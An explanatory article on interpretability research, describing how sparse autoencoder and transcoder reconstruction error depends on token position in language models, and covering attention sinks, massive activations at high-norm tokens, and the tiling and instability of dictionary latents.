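# Position-dependent reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders and transcoders in language models

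## What does it mean to measure reconstruction error by position?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders, together called *sparse dictionaries*, are tools for studying the inside of a language model. Each takes a vector from the model and approximates a target vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection, in the hope that a person can attach a meaning to each direction. In practice the approximation is never exact, and the size of the error depends on how far into the text the input vector occurs. Most published scores are averages over all tokens, which hide that dependence.

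### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it predicts the next one. A token's *context position* is its place in that sequence, counting from 1. Many tokenizers put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at position 1, before the text.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token, a few hundred numbers long in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and passes it through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the *residual stream*. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the vector equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the layers before. Attention layers move information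 between tokens, by reading from the stream at one position and writing to the stream at another. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) work on each position separately. With xₜ for the vector at position t, a standard transformer block computes

mₜ = xₜ + attention(xₜ; x₁, …, xₜ)

new xₜ = mₜ + MLP(mₜ)

The list in the first line stops at t because attention never draws on later tokens. The vector at position 1 depends only on the first token, while the vector at position 500 can carry information from 500 tokens. This difference is the simplest reason to expect vectors at some positions to be harder to reconstruct than others.

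### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers would like to read these vectors, and the model's individual neurons are poor units for doing so, since one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) offers a different set of units. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a release of several hundred SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, use the standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is

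f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df(x) + c

The encoder (the matrix E, the offset b and the function σ) turns x into a much longer list f(x) of activation strengths, nearly all of which σ sets to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by its own direction, a column of D, and adds the results to the offset c. A unit with its strength and direction is called a *latent*. Many papers use the word "feature" instead, but Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" because it distinguishes the learned unit from whatever concept the model may use. Their SAEs have between about 16,000 and a million latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million on GPT-4.

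Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make a loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

The first term is the squared length of the error. The penalty, weighted by λ, pushes the dictionary towards few active latents. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the activation strengths (an L1 penalty), which as a side effect shrinks every strength towards zero. The JumpReLU SAEs of *Jumping Ahead* (2024) give each latent a learned threshold, below which it stays off, and penalise the number of latents that are on. Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

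Nothing in this procedure refers to position. The SAE's only input is x, and Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their training vectors in buckets of about a million. If the error still changes along a text, the vectors must differ between positions in a way that affects how well a few latents can reconstruct them.

A *transcoder* has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE but a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so the error term becomes ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖². A transcoder can therefore substitute for the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE on the MLP's output describes only the result. Researchers can then trace a latent's effect on another latent in a later layer by multiplying the first latent's strength on a given text by a fixed number calculated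 from the weights. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use the same definition for the Gemma 3 models, taking the input just after the normalisation step that precedes the MLP. They also train "skip" transcoders, which add a linear map from input to output so that the latents need only account for the rest.

The latents are often readable. Dunefsky and colleagues describe one in GPT-2 small that fires on name fragments such as "owsky" and "kowski", mostly from Polish surnames. They also inspected 50 random transcoder latents and 50 random SAE latents without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents.

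Once the latents have meanings, people use the dictionary as a stand-in for the model, explaining an output by listing the active latents and tracing how they influence one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds a "replacement model" in which a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can write to the outputs of several MLP layers, replaces all the MLPs. For an 18-layer model, the largest version gave the same most likely next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts, which excluded tokens that were very easy for the original to predict. Because errors can compound from layer to layer, Ameisen and colleagues the missing part back in as separate "error nodes" when they explain a single prompt, and these nodes have no explanation of their own. Reconstruction error therefore measures how much of the model an explanation leaves out, and if it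 varies with position, explanations are more trustworthy at some positions than at others.

### The usual scores

The *L0* is the number of latents active on a token, usually averaged over tokens. Any error figure must be reported with the L0, because a dictionary that is allowed more active latents can reconstruct better. Low error at a given L0 still doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is useful. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token, and we would learn nothing from it.

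The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) compares the squared error with that of a trivial guess:

FVU = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the mean vector. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means reconstruction no better than outputting x̄ every time. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compute x̄ from the training data. For a transcoder, the MLP's output replaces x throughout.

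FVU treats all directions alike, though the model may depend heavily on some and hardly at all on others. *Splicing* tests that dependence. The researcher runs the model, replaces x by x̂ at the chosen layer, and lets the later layers carry on from there. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) has a compact notation, CE(φ), for the model's average next-token cross-entropy when a function φ sits at that point in the network. (Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.) The *delta loss* is then

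delta loss = CE(dictionary) − CE(identity)

where the identity function leaves x as it was. Some papers convert this into "loss recovered", a percentage on which setting x to zero scores 0 and the untouched model scores 100. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that poor dictionaries still score well. Their 16-million-latent SAE recovered 98.2% by that measure, yet GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in had the loss of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The plain difference avoids the problem.

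SAEs with similar FVU can differ in delta loss. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly comparable FVU for SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but delta loss was consistently higher on the residual stream. Their explanation is that every later layer depends on the residual stream, while a single layer's output is a small part of it.

Denominators vary between papers too. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) divides by the mean of ‖x‖², without subtracting x̄. This equals the variance plus ‖x̄‖², so the same errors give a lower figure when the mean vector is far from zero. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) divides the length of each token's error by the length of that token's vector, so a very long vector counts no more than a short one. FVU is a ratio of two averages, and a few very long vectors can dominate both.

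### From one average to a curve

Lieberum and colleagues computed their main scores on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, leaving out special tokens such as BOS. That pools about two million vectors into each number. Measuring by position means taking the same vectors, fixing t, and averaging over the texts only:

e(t) = mean over texts of ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖²

L0 can also be plotted by position, and the two curves are best read together. A TopK dictionary uses the same k latents on every token, so if a position has more to encode, only the error can increase. A JumpReLU dictionary can activate more latents at that position, so part of the difficulty may appear in L0 instead.

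Delta loss is harder to split by position. The usual method is to splice at all positions and compare the loss at position t with and without the splice. Attention carries earlier errors forward, so the result reflects reconstructions at positions 1 to t. Measuring the effect of an error at position t alone would require splicing only there and summing the change in loss at t and all later positions. The two measurements can differ greatly for a token that later tokens attend to. Per-position delta loss is also noisier, because each point on the curve uses 2,048 values, compared with two million for the pooled score. Lieberum and colleagues report that theirs was too noisy to measure the effect of position robustly.

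The squared error e(t) has no such ambiguity, but it needs a scale. One option is to divide by the variance at that position,

v(t) = mean over texts of ‖xₜ − x̄ₜ‖²

where x̄ₜ is the mean vector at position t. The other is to divide by V, the variance of the whole dataset around its overall mean x̄. Suppose a dataset has only two positions, with the same mean vector, and these made-up values:

| | Position 2 | Position 200 |
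|---|---|---|
| Squared error e(t) | 20 | 30 |
| Variance at that position v(t) | 100 | 300 |
| e(t) / v(t) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| e(t) / V, with V = 200 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Reconstruction error at position 2 is twice that at position 200 when each is divided by the variance at its own position, but lower when both are divided by the variance of the whole dataset. The dictionary loses a larger share of the variation between texts at position 2, but a larger absolute amount at position 200, where activations vary more.

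Dividing e(t) by V rescales the curve without changing its shape, and the resulting values average to the pooled FVU (0.125 in the example). The ratios e(t)/v(t) average to 0.15, which is not the pooled FVU. But they better indicate whether the dictionary reconstructs vectors less accurately at some positions, since e(t) may rise only because the vectors there vary more.

This second method can fail at the first position. If every text begins with the same BOS token, the vector at position 1 is identical in every text, because there are no earlier tokens to change it. Then v(1) is zero and the ratio is undefined. Replacing x̄ₜ with the overall mean x̄ gives a usable denominator, but the denominator then includes the distance between the position's mean and the overall mean, and a dictionary can get a low score just by reproducing that fixed offset.

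Published curves use different normalizations. Lieberum and colleagues plot the reconstruction loss after scaling all vectors by a single constant, which gives the same shape as dividing by V. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, that loss starts close to zero and climbs rapidly over the first few tokens. This curve alone doesn't show how much of the climb comes from poorer reconstruction and how much from greater variance. Gao and colleagues instead rescale every vector to length 1 before it reaches the SAE, so differences in length don't affect the error. They then divide by the error of always predicting the mean. They also find later tokens harder to reconstruct.

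### Three patterns

Three patterns can appear in such curves. One comes from *high-norm tokens*, the few tokens, very often including the first, whose vectors are many times longer than the rest. Gao and colleagues found that norms at the first position of GPT-2 small were more than ten times those at other positions, except near the input and at the final layer. These large norms usually come from massive activations, which are extreme values in a few dimensions. They occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their content.

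Another is *rising error within the training length*. Among ordinary tokens at positions well represented in the dictionary's training data, the error grows over the start of a context and then levels off or changes more slowly. The last is *failure beyond the training length*, where some dictionaries break down at positions later than any they were trained on. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens in all their experiments, so every position from 65 onwards would be beyond the training length of their SAEs.

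## Why do the first token and a few others have such large activations?

The very large activations at the first position are a by-product of attention. At most tokens, many attention heads have no useful information to retrieve, and during training most language models learn to direct those heads' attention to one particular token. An early layer marks that token by adding a few enormous values to its activation vector.

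### Attention weights must sum to one

An attention head at position t compares a query, computed from the vector at t, with a key for every token up to t. This gives each token j a score sⱼ. The softmax function turns the scores into weights,

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

and the head outputs the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. The weights are positive and always sum to one, so a head can't switch itself off by giving every token zero weight. It can come close by putting nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is short.

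*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head of this kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it and copies information from it. Otherwise the head attends to the BOS token, which has the shortest value vector in the paper's example, so the head adds very little to the residual stream.

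Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named these tokens "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, after encountering them while trying to process very long texts efficiently. When Llama-2-13B kept the keys and values of only the 1,024 most recent tokens, its perplexity (the exponential of the average cross-entropy, so lower is better) was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens plus the 1,020 most recent ones reduced it to 5.40. Perplexity was 5.60 when line breaks replaced those four tokens, so their position mattered far more than their content. Xiao and colleagues' explanation is that every later token can attend to the first few, so training can most easily turn those into sinks.

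### How a token gets its massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that sink tokens also look unusual inside the residual stream. A handful of their values are thousands of times larger than the rest:

| Model | Largest value | Second largest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 0.4 |
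| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 0.3 |

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" defines a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median. On a short input to LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 values were massive, always in the same two dimensions.

In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has such massive values, and the two of them alone give its vector a length of about 1,490. An ordinary vector in that model would have a length of about 79 if all 5,120 of its entries were 1.1, a size that only the top tenth reach. Variance and squared error depend on squared length, which is over 350 times as large for the first token as for this hypothetical vector.

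*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these values through the network. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second of 32 layers writes them in a single step. Later layers typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller in the affected dimensions, so the massive values hardly change until the MLP in layer 31 cancels them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, layer 7 of 36 writes the values and the last two layers cancel them.

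The MLPs in these models multiply two linear functions of their input, one of which first goes through a mild nonlinearity. For the tokens in question that nonlinearity changes almost nothing. The output in an affected dimension k is then approximately

MLP(h)ₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

where h is the normalised input, λₖ is a very large constant, and s is a fixed direction. Normalisation gives every h about the same length, so the size of the output depends on how closely h points along s, and doubling s · h quadruples it. The affected dimensions share almost the same s, which explains why they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

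This formula comes from Llama 2 7B, and its details may not carry over to every model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained models with other MLP designs and one with only attention layers. Massive activations appeared in all of them, but in the attention-only model they were smaller and built up over several layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds one early layer where the values first emerge, but attributes them jointly to the MLP's weights and the normalisation step before it. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to a single channel, and argues that an assumption behind an earlier explanation from the same year holds for only a few models. In all these accounts, an early layer writes the values and the residual stream carries them onwards, but the accounts differ on what triggers the write.

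### Why the first position triggers the write

The first token can attend only to itself. Its attention output is therefore a fixed linear function of its own vector, while every later token receives a mixture. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, show with a simple model why this leaves a detectable signal. Suppose that all value vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of α with some common direction, and are otherwise random. The expected squared length of the attention output is then

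α² + (1 − α²) × E[Σⱼ wⱼ²]

The first position has only one weight, which is 1, so the expression equals 1. If a later token spreads its weight evenly over n tokens, the sum is 1/n, and the expression falls towards α² as n grows because the random parts of the value vectors partly cancel.

The measured difference is modest. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, run without BOS, the attention output has an average length of 0.87 at the first token, 0.82 at the second, 0.73 at the fifth and 0.59 at the 65th. The MLPs that follow amplify this difference. After two layers, the first-token vectors of different texts point in almost the same direction. Peng and colleagues also cite an experiment by Li and colleagues that tests the cause more directly. Preventing any later token from attending to earlier tokens was enough to turn that later token into a sink.

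The identity of the first token hardly matters. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every token in the vocabulary at the first position of seven Llama and Qwen models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations. Most exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed from their random initial values during training.

Full stops and line breaks later in the text can also develop these large activations. In the early layers, many attention heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself, regardless of the preceding text. The attention output therefore resembles that of the first token, which has nothing before it, and the same MLP amplifies it.

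The massive values in turn help attention heads attend to the token. Before each attention layer, normalisation rescales the token's vector to a fixed length, which shrinks the few enormous entries to a moderate size and all the others to nearly zero. All high-norm tokens therefore enter attention as nearly the same vector and produce nearly the same key. In heads where queries from ordinary tokens match that key better than ordinary keys, the high-norm token receives most of the attention weight.

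### What sinks are for

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether the massive activations carry information about the text. When they replaced these activations with their averages over 100 sequences, the perplexity of LLaMA2-7B on WikiText stayed at 5.47. When they set them to zero instead, the perplexity of LLaMA2-13B rose from 4.88 to 5,729. The activations are effectively constants, but the rest of the network depends on them. They interpret the activations as a bias term, because the sink's value vector contributes almost the same amount to the attention output of every later token. This fits with the apostrophe head in Gemma, where the constant contribution is close to zero.

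Researchers disagree more about why models need such a constant. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks limit over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information across tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors could become too similar to be useful. Attention to a sink doesn't mix information between ordinary tokens. When they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if BOS was missing. If they are right, deeper models should have more sinks, and in Llama 3.1 the share of heads with a strong sink increases from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Models trained on longer contexts should also have more sinks. Their own 120-million-parameter models had almost none when trained on 128-token contexts and many more when trained on longer ones.

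Sun, Canziani and colleagues connect sinks with short contexts instead. In their view, a sink lets a head concentrate on nearby words by ignoring distant ones. They trained models of 7 billion parameters and varied the positions that counted towards the training loss. With positions 1 to 4,096, 46% of heads had a sink, compared with 42% for positions 1 to 256 and 13% for positions 1,024 to 4,096. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that long contexts create the need for sinks. But they don't directly contradict the measurements of Barbero and colleagues, because the effect of length may level off before 256 tokens in a model almost 60 times larger. Sun, Canziani and colleagues didn't test a maximum below 256 positions.

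Researchers also disagree about whether massive activations cause attention sinks or the reverse. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* treats sinks as a consequence of massive activations, which make the first token's vector nearly constant, and rejects the softmax explanation of Xiao and colleagues. This fits standard pretrained models, where sinks appear in the layers just after the massive activations. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that models trained with a different normalisation design kept their sinks while losing most of their massive activations. So models seem to use massive activations as the usual way to create sinks, but to need sinks for some other reason. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, an ICML 2026 paper, extends the over-mixing account to both phenomena, arguing that they work together to limit mixing and that sinks reduce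 it among ordinary tokens.

### The rise and fall across layers

A convenient measure of the effect is the share of variance on the *first principal component* (PC1), the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. If a fraction p of the tokens lies at a distance D from all the others in one direction, those tokens add p(1 − p)D² to the variance. Because this term grows with the square of D, a few distant tokens can account for almost all of the variance.

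Delisle and Tan measured this share at every layer of Pythia-160M, numbering its 12 layers from 0:

| Output of | Variance on PC1 |
|---|---|
| Token embedding | 5.0% |
| Layer 0 | 9.8% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% |
| Layer 3 | 92.7% |
| Layer 6 | 92.4% |
| Layer 8 | 87.3% |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% |
| Final normalisation | 6.0% |

In three randomly initialised copies of the model, the share stayed between 3.7% and 5.0% at every layer, so training produces the effect. The build-up takes about four layers here, compared with one in Llama 2 7B. The decline is also less clean than it would be if a single layer cancelled the massive values, and the share partly recovers in the last layer before normalisation removes the differences in length. This may be partly because the table shows a share, which can fall either because the massive values shrink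 or because ordinary tokens begin to vary more. The decline is cleaner in the larger Pythia-1.4B, where the share falls from 93% in the middle of the model to 11% at the last layer.

These large activations may barely affect an SAE trained on an early or final layer, but they have their full effect on one trained on a middle layer of the same model, where researchers often place SAEs.

### High-norm tokens are not always first

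Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted models by where the massive activations occur. In GPT-2, MPT and LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has them. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break in the text has them too. In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they also occur at other delimiters and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar list of sink tokens in newer models that replace some attention layers with cheaper ones. In those models, the sink tokens' activations are less consistently among the largest, so a sink token may not be a high-norm token.

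To see how much depends on the first position, Delisle and Tan calculated PC1 again after leaving that position out. They used 128 texts of up to 128 tokens and the middle layer of each model:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run without BOS | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
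| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2, and in Llama run normally, the first token accounts for nearly all of the effect. Pythia and Qwen still have other high-norm tokens without the first token.

There may be few high-norm tokens besides the first. If we assume that all high-norm tokens lie equally far from the rest, we can use the variance formula to estimate their number roughly. For Pythia-1.4B, the two percentages give about 120 additional high-norm tokens in the 128 texts, or roughly one per text. That would be consistent with a single delimiter having a large activation in addition to the first token, as in LLaMA2-7B, although Delisle and Tan don't identify the tokens.

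Training helps explain why removing BOS takes Llama from 2.9% to 91.3%. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with BOS fixed at the first position of every context. Removing BOS when running these models cut the share of heads with a sink at the first position from 91% to 0.05%, and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Other models were trained with BOS at the start of every document and could attend only within a document. Removing BOS from these models cut the share of heads with a sink at the first token from 83% to 50%, and barely changed the loss.

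Llama belongs to the second group, the models that coped without BOS. Peng and colleagues found that removing BOS from Llama-3.1-8B weakens the sink only in the first two layers. In later layers, about 95% of heads have a sink with or without BOS. In Mistral-7B, removing BOS reduces the share of heads with a sink, across all layers, from 87% to 2%. They attribute the difference to Mistral's training with sliding-window attention, in which tokens beyond the first window could not attend to BOS. This can't be the whole reason, because every token could attend to BOS in the fixed-BOS models of Barbero and colleagues, and those models also failed without it. It may matter more that Meta trained Llama 3 with attention restricted to single documents, much like the other models that coped.

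So without BOS, Llama makes the first word of the text a high-norm token. Leaving out the first position removes that word, so the remaining 91% must come from other tokens that became high-norm. On the equal-distance assumption, about 30 of the roughly 9,800 tokens would be enough, but more would be needed if they lie closer to the rest. They could be tokens just after the first, since the signal that triggers the MLP fades only gradually with position. Or they could be some of the delimiters that normally attend to BOS in the early layers but attend to themselves when it is missing. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but a list of the longest vectors by token and position would probably settle the question.

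The small drop in Gemma-2-2B's PC1 share when the first position is left out, from 76.5% to 66.7%, is misleading as evidence that this is another model with many high-norm tokens. Delisle and Tan dropped the first slot of each stored array, which may not have held BOS. Software that processes several texts together pads the shorter ones to equal length, and if the padding goes on the left, BOS is in the first slot only when a text fills all 128 slots. The token counts imply that about 50 of the 128 texts did so. Removing BOS from those texts alone would lower the share to about 67%, which matches the observed figure. With contexts of up to 512 tokens, which hardly any of the texts would fill, leaving out the first slot did not change the share (70.8% both times).

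The column that excludes special tokens at all positions avoids this problem, and there Gemma's share falls to 14.9%. Without BOS, Gemma's share is 8.8% over all tokens, including the first. Unlike Llama, Gemma doesn't seem to produce another high-norm token to replace BOS, so its first token no longer has a high norm.

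## How well do dictionaries reconstruct high-norm tokens, and what do the remaining errors cost?

High-norm tokens get some of the best reconstruction scores because nearly all of each vector's length lies in one predictable direction. But the remaining error can be a tiny fraction of the vector and still be larger than an ordinary token's entire vector. In GPT-2 small, replacing the original vector with its reconstruction worsens the prediction at the first token more than at any other position.

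### The first position in GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues compared reconstruction error with delta loss at the first position in each layer. In the middle layers, where the first token has a very large norm, its normalised error was exceptionally low, but splicing in the reconstruction raised the loss on its next-token prediction considerably more than it did at other positions. In the earliest layers and the last one, where the first token's norm is closer to that of other tokens, both measures were more typical.

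The first token attends only to itself, so the extra loss must come from errors in its own reconstruction. The figure excludes any harm to later tokens.

The error is low because first-token vectors from different texts are almost identical, so a dictionary that reproduces their common part reconstructs each vector almost completely.

To explain the high loss, Gao and colleagues suggest that the large component mainly serves attention at later tokens, and that the first token's prediction doesn't need it. The model may subtract it near the end, as the late MLP layers in Llama 2 and Qwen3 do. If so, the first token's prediction depends on what remains, which is the small text-specific part of the vector plus the whole reconstruction error. That small part has little effect on a normalised error score. In GPT-2, the only direct evidence Gao and colleagues give is that the unusual losses appear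 at the same layers as the large norms, but a later experiment, described below, also supports their explanation.

### A small share of a very long vector

Suppose a token's vector is r times as long as an ordinary one, and the reconstruction misses a fraction ε of its squared length. The error is then r√ε times as long as an ordinary vector. If r = 10, a reconstruction that captures 99% of the squared length still has an error as long as an ordinary vector. If r = 50, the error is that long even when the reconstruction captures 99.96%.

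Delisle and Tan measured these errors in TopK SAEs with 64 active latents, trained on the middle layer of each model. The table shows the error outside PC1, which makes up more than 99.7% of the total. The distances are rough estimates from their variance figures, again assuming that all high-norm tokens lie equally far from the rest.

| Model | Squared distance of high-norm tokens from the rest | Squared error, high-norm tokens | Squared error, ordinary tokens |
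|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 9 million | 247 | 576 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.5 million | 159 | 385 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 225 million | 21,004 | 1,167 |

In all three models, the error on high-norm tokens is at most about 0.01% of the squared distance. In Qwen, that is still 18 times the error on ordinary tokens and about 4.5 times an average token's entire variance outside PC1. The relative error is about the same in Pythia, but the absolute error is small because the vectors are much shorter.

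So a long vector doesn't have to mean a large absolute error, and in GPT-2 the high-norm tokens have less error than ordinary ones. This seems to conflict with the first-position losses that Gao and colleagues found in the same model, but a difference in how the two groups trained their SAEs is a plausible explanation. Delisle and Tan used the raw vectors, so an error of a given size counts equally on every token. Gao and colleagues first scaled every vector to the same length. For a vector ten times as long as the others, this divides the weight of a given squared error by a hundred, and restoring the original length makes the error large again. Neither group compared first-position losses under the two kinds of training.

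### Where the active latents go

Delisle and Tan define a latent's *alignment* with PC1 as the squared cosine of the angle between its decoder direction and PC1, which ranges from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel). On high-norm tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active latents have an alignment of at least 0.01. On ordinary tokens, the average is 2.9 latents in GPT-2, 1.3 in Pythia-1.4B and 26.9 in Qwen.

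An alignment of 0.01 is weak, corresponding to an angle of 84 degrees, but it is about eight times the average of 0.0013 for a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

The TopK rule probably explains why these latents take nearly every place. It ranks latents by the dot product of their encoder rows with the input. A high-norm vector in GPT-2 extends about 3,000 units along PC1, so an encoder row of length 1 with a cosine of 0.05 to PC1 scores 150. The rest of a typical vector is about 64 units long, so a row of the same length that matched it perfectly would score 64. Real encoder rows vary in length, but the imbalance is large enough that latents slightly aligned with PC1 can displace those that describe the token's content.

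The 27 aligned latents on Qwen's ordinary tokens may be a side effect of centring. Delisle and Tan subtract the mean of all vectors before training, and the high-norm tokens pull that mean about 280 units along PC1, away from the ordinary tokens. Apart from this shift, the ordinary tokens typically vary by less than 70 units. The SAE's learned offset could in principle undo the shift, but with their learning rate and number of steps, each entry can move by only about 6 units. Some latents may therefore have to correct the shift on every ordinary token.

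### Tiling

Delisle and Tan found that SAEs usually use dozens of latents, which they call *tiles*, to reproduce a single direction, PC1, even though one latent should be enough. Each tile points partly along PC1 and partly in other directions, and the components in other directions cancel when the tiles are active together.

Their simplest construction uses two. Let v be the PC1 direction, a the amount of it to reconstruct, and u any direction at right angles to v. Take two latents with directions

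d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

and give each the strength a / (2 cos θ). Their sum is exactly a · v, because the u parts cancel. This works for every choice of u and every angle θ below 90 degrees, so there are infinitely many perfect solutions. A TopK loss counts only the reconstruction error, so it doesn't favour any of them, and the random starting weights can decide which one a training run reaches.

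Each of the ten models studied had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of the latents in use. In GPT-2, the number of tiles depended mainly on how many latents could be active at once. The median was 35 tiles with 32 active latents, 65 with 64, and about 70 with 128. Doubling the size of the dictionary made almost no difference.

Delisle and Tan also measured the cancellation directly. For a group of PC1-aligned latents, they summed the squared lengths of the separate contributions outside PC1 and divided by the squared length of the combined contribution. The ratio was 457 in Qwen and 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B, the least affected model. For random groups of latents, it was just below 1.

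Cancellation makes a single latent look extremely important. In the two-latent example with an alignment of 0.01, removing both latents leaves an error as long as the original vector, but removing only one leaves an error five times that long, nearly all of it along u, a direction unrelated to the vector.

### The most important latents do not recur

A common way to rank latents by importance is to set each one to zero in the reconstruction and record how much the model's loss increases. Delisle and Tan did this for SAEs trained with different random seeds, and counted a latent as matched if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in the other SAE. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 latents chosen at random. Qwen and three of the Pythia models gave similar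 results.

The failures are closely related to alignment. Latents with almost no alignment recur at the ordinary rate for their dictionary, while only 0 to 2.6% of tiles recur. Every latent with an alignment of at least 0.6 recurs in every run. Four of the ten dictionaries had exactly one such latent, the Gemma-2-2B dictionary had two, and the other five had none.

To see why the tiles rank so high, Delisle and Tan split each top-50 latent's contribution into its PC1 part and the remainder. In GPT-2, removing only the remainder reproduced 98% of the increase in loss, and removing only the PC1 part about 1%. The ranking therefore mostly measures the damage from broken cancellation. Together, though, the aligned latents carry something the model depends on. In Qwen, removing 141 of them at once raised the loss by 7.7, while removing only their PC1 parts raised it by 6.1 and removing only the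 remainders by 0.7.

Most of the damage in GPT-2 appears to fall on the first token's prediction. When Delisle and Tan left the loss at that position out of the ranking, the share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 5.5% to 70%, with no change to the SAEs. This result supports Gao and colleagues' hypothesis that an error outside PC1 harms the first token's prediction but affects later tokens much less, because they mostly need the large component.

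Part of the instability comes from replacing activations with zero. A tile may be strongly active on every high-norm token, so zeroing it puts the model in a state that never normally occurs. Delisle and Tan therefore also tried replacing each active latent's activation with another of that latent's active values. In GPT-2, 83% of the top 50 then recurred, so zeroing accounts for most of the instability there. Only 27.5% recurred in Pythia-1.4B, and 52% in Qwen.

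Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their starting weights, and found that the latents that almost never recur matter little. Removing random sets of these latents changed the loss less than removing a quarter as many latents that almost always recur. Both results can be true because, across a whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan also find that more important latents are slightly more likely to recur. The relationship reverses only among the most important latents, so a random sample of non-recurring latents would contain few tiles.

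Gerasimov and colleagues also show that non-recurring latents together span much the same space in every run, even though their individual directions differ. Tiling is an extreme case, since PC1 is the same in every run and only the latents that reconstruct it change.

### Testing the explanation

If tiling happens because the TopK loss does not depend on the activation strengths, a penalty on their sum should reduce it. In the two-latent construction, the strengths add up to a / cos θ, which is smallest when both latents point along PC1. Delisle and Tan added such an L1 penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAEs. The share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the L0 and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%.

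Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found that only 0.3% of latents almost never recurred in an SAE trained with an L1 penalty instead of TopK, compared with 9.8% in a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. But their L1 dictionary explained less of the variance, 83% compared with 89% for the TopK dictionary.

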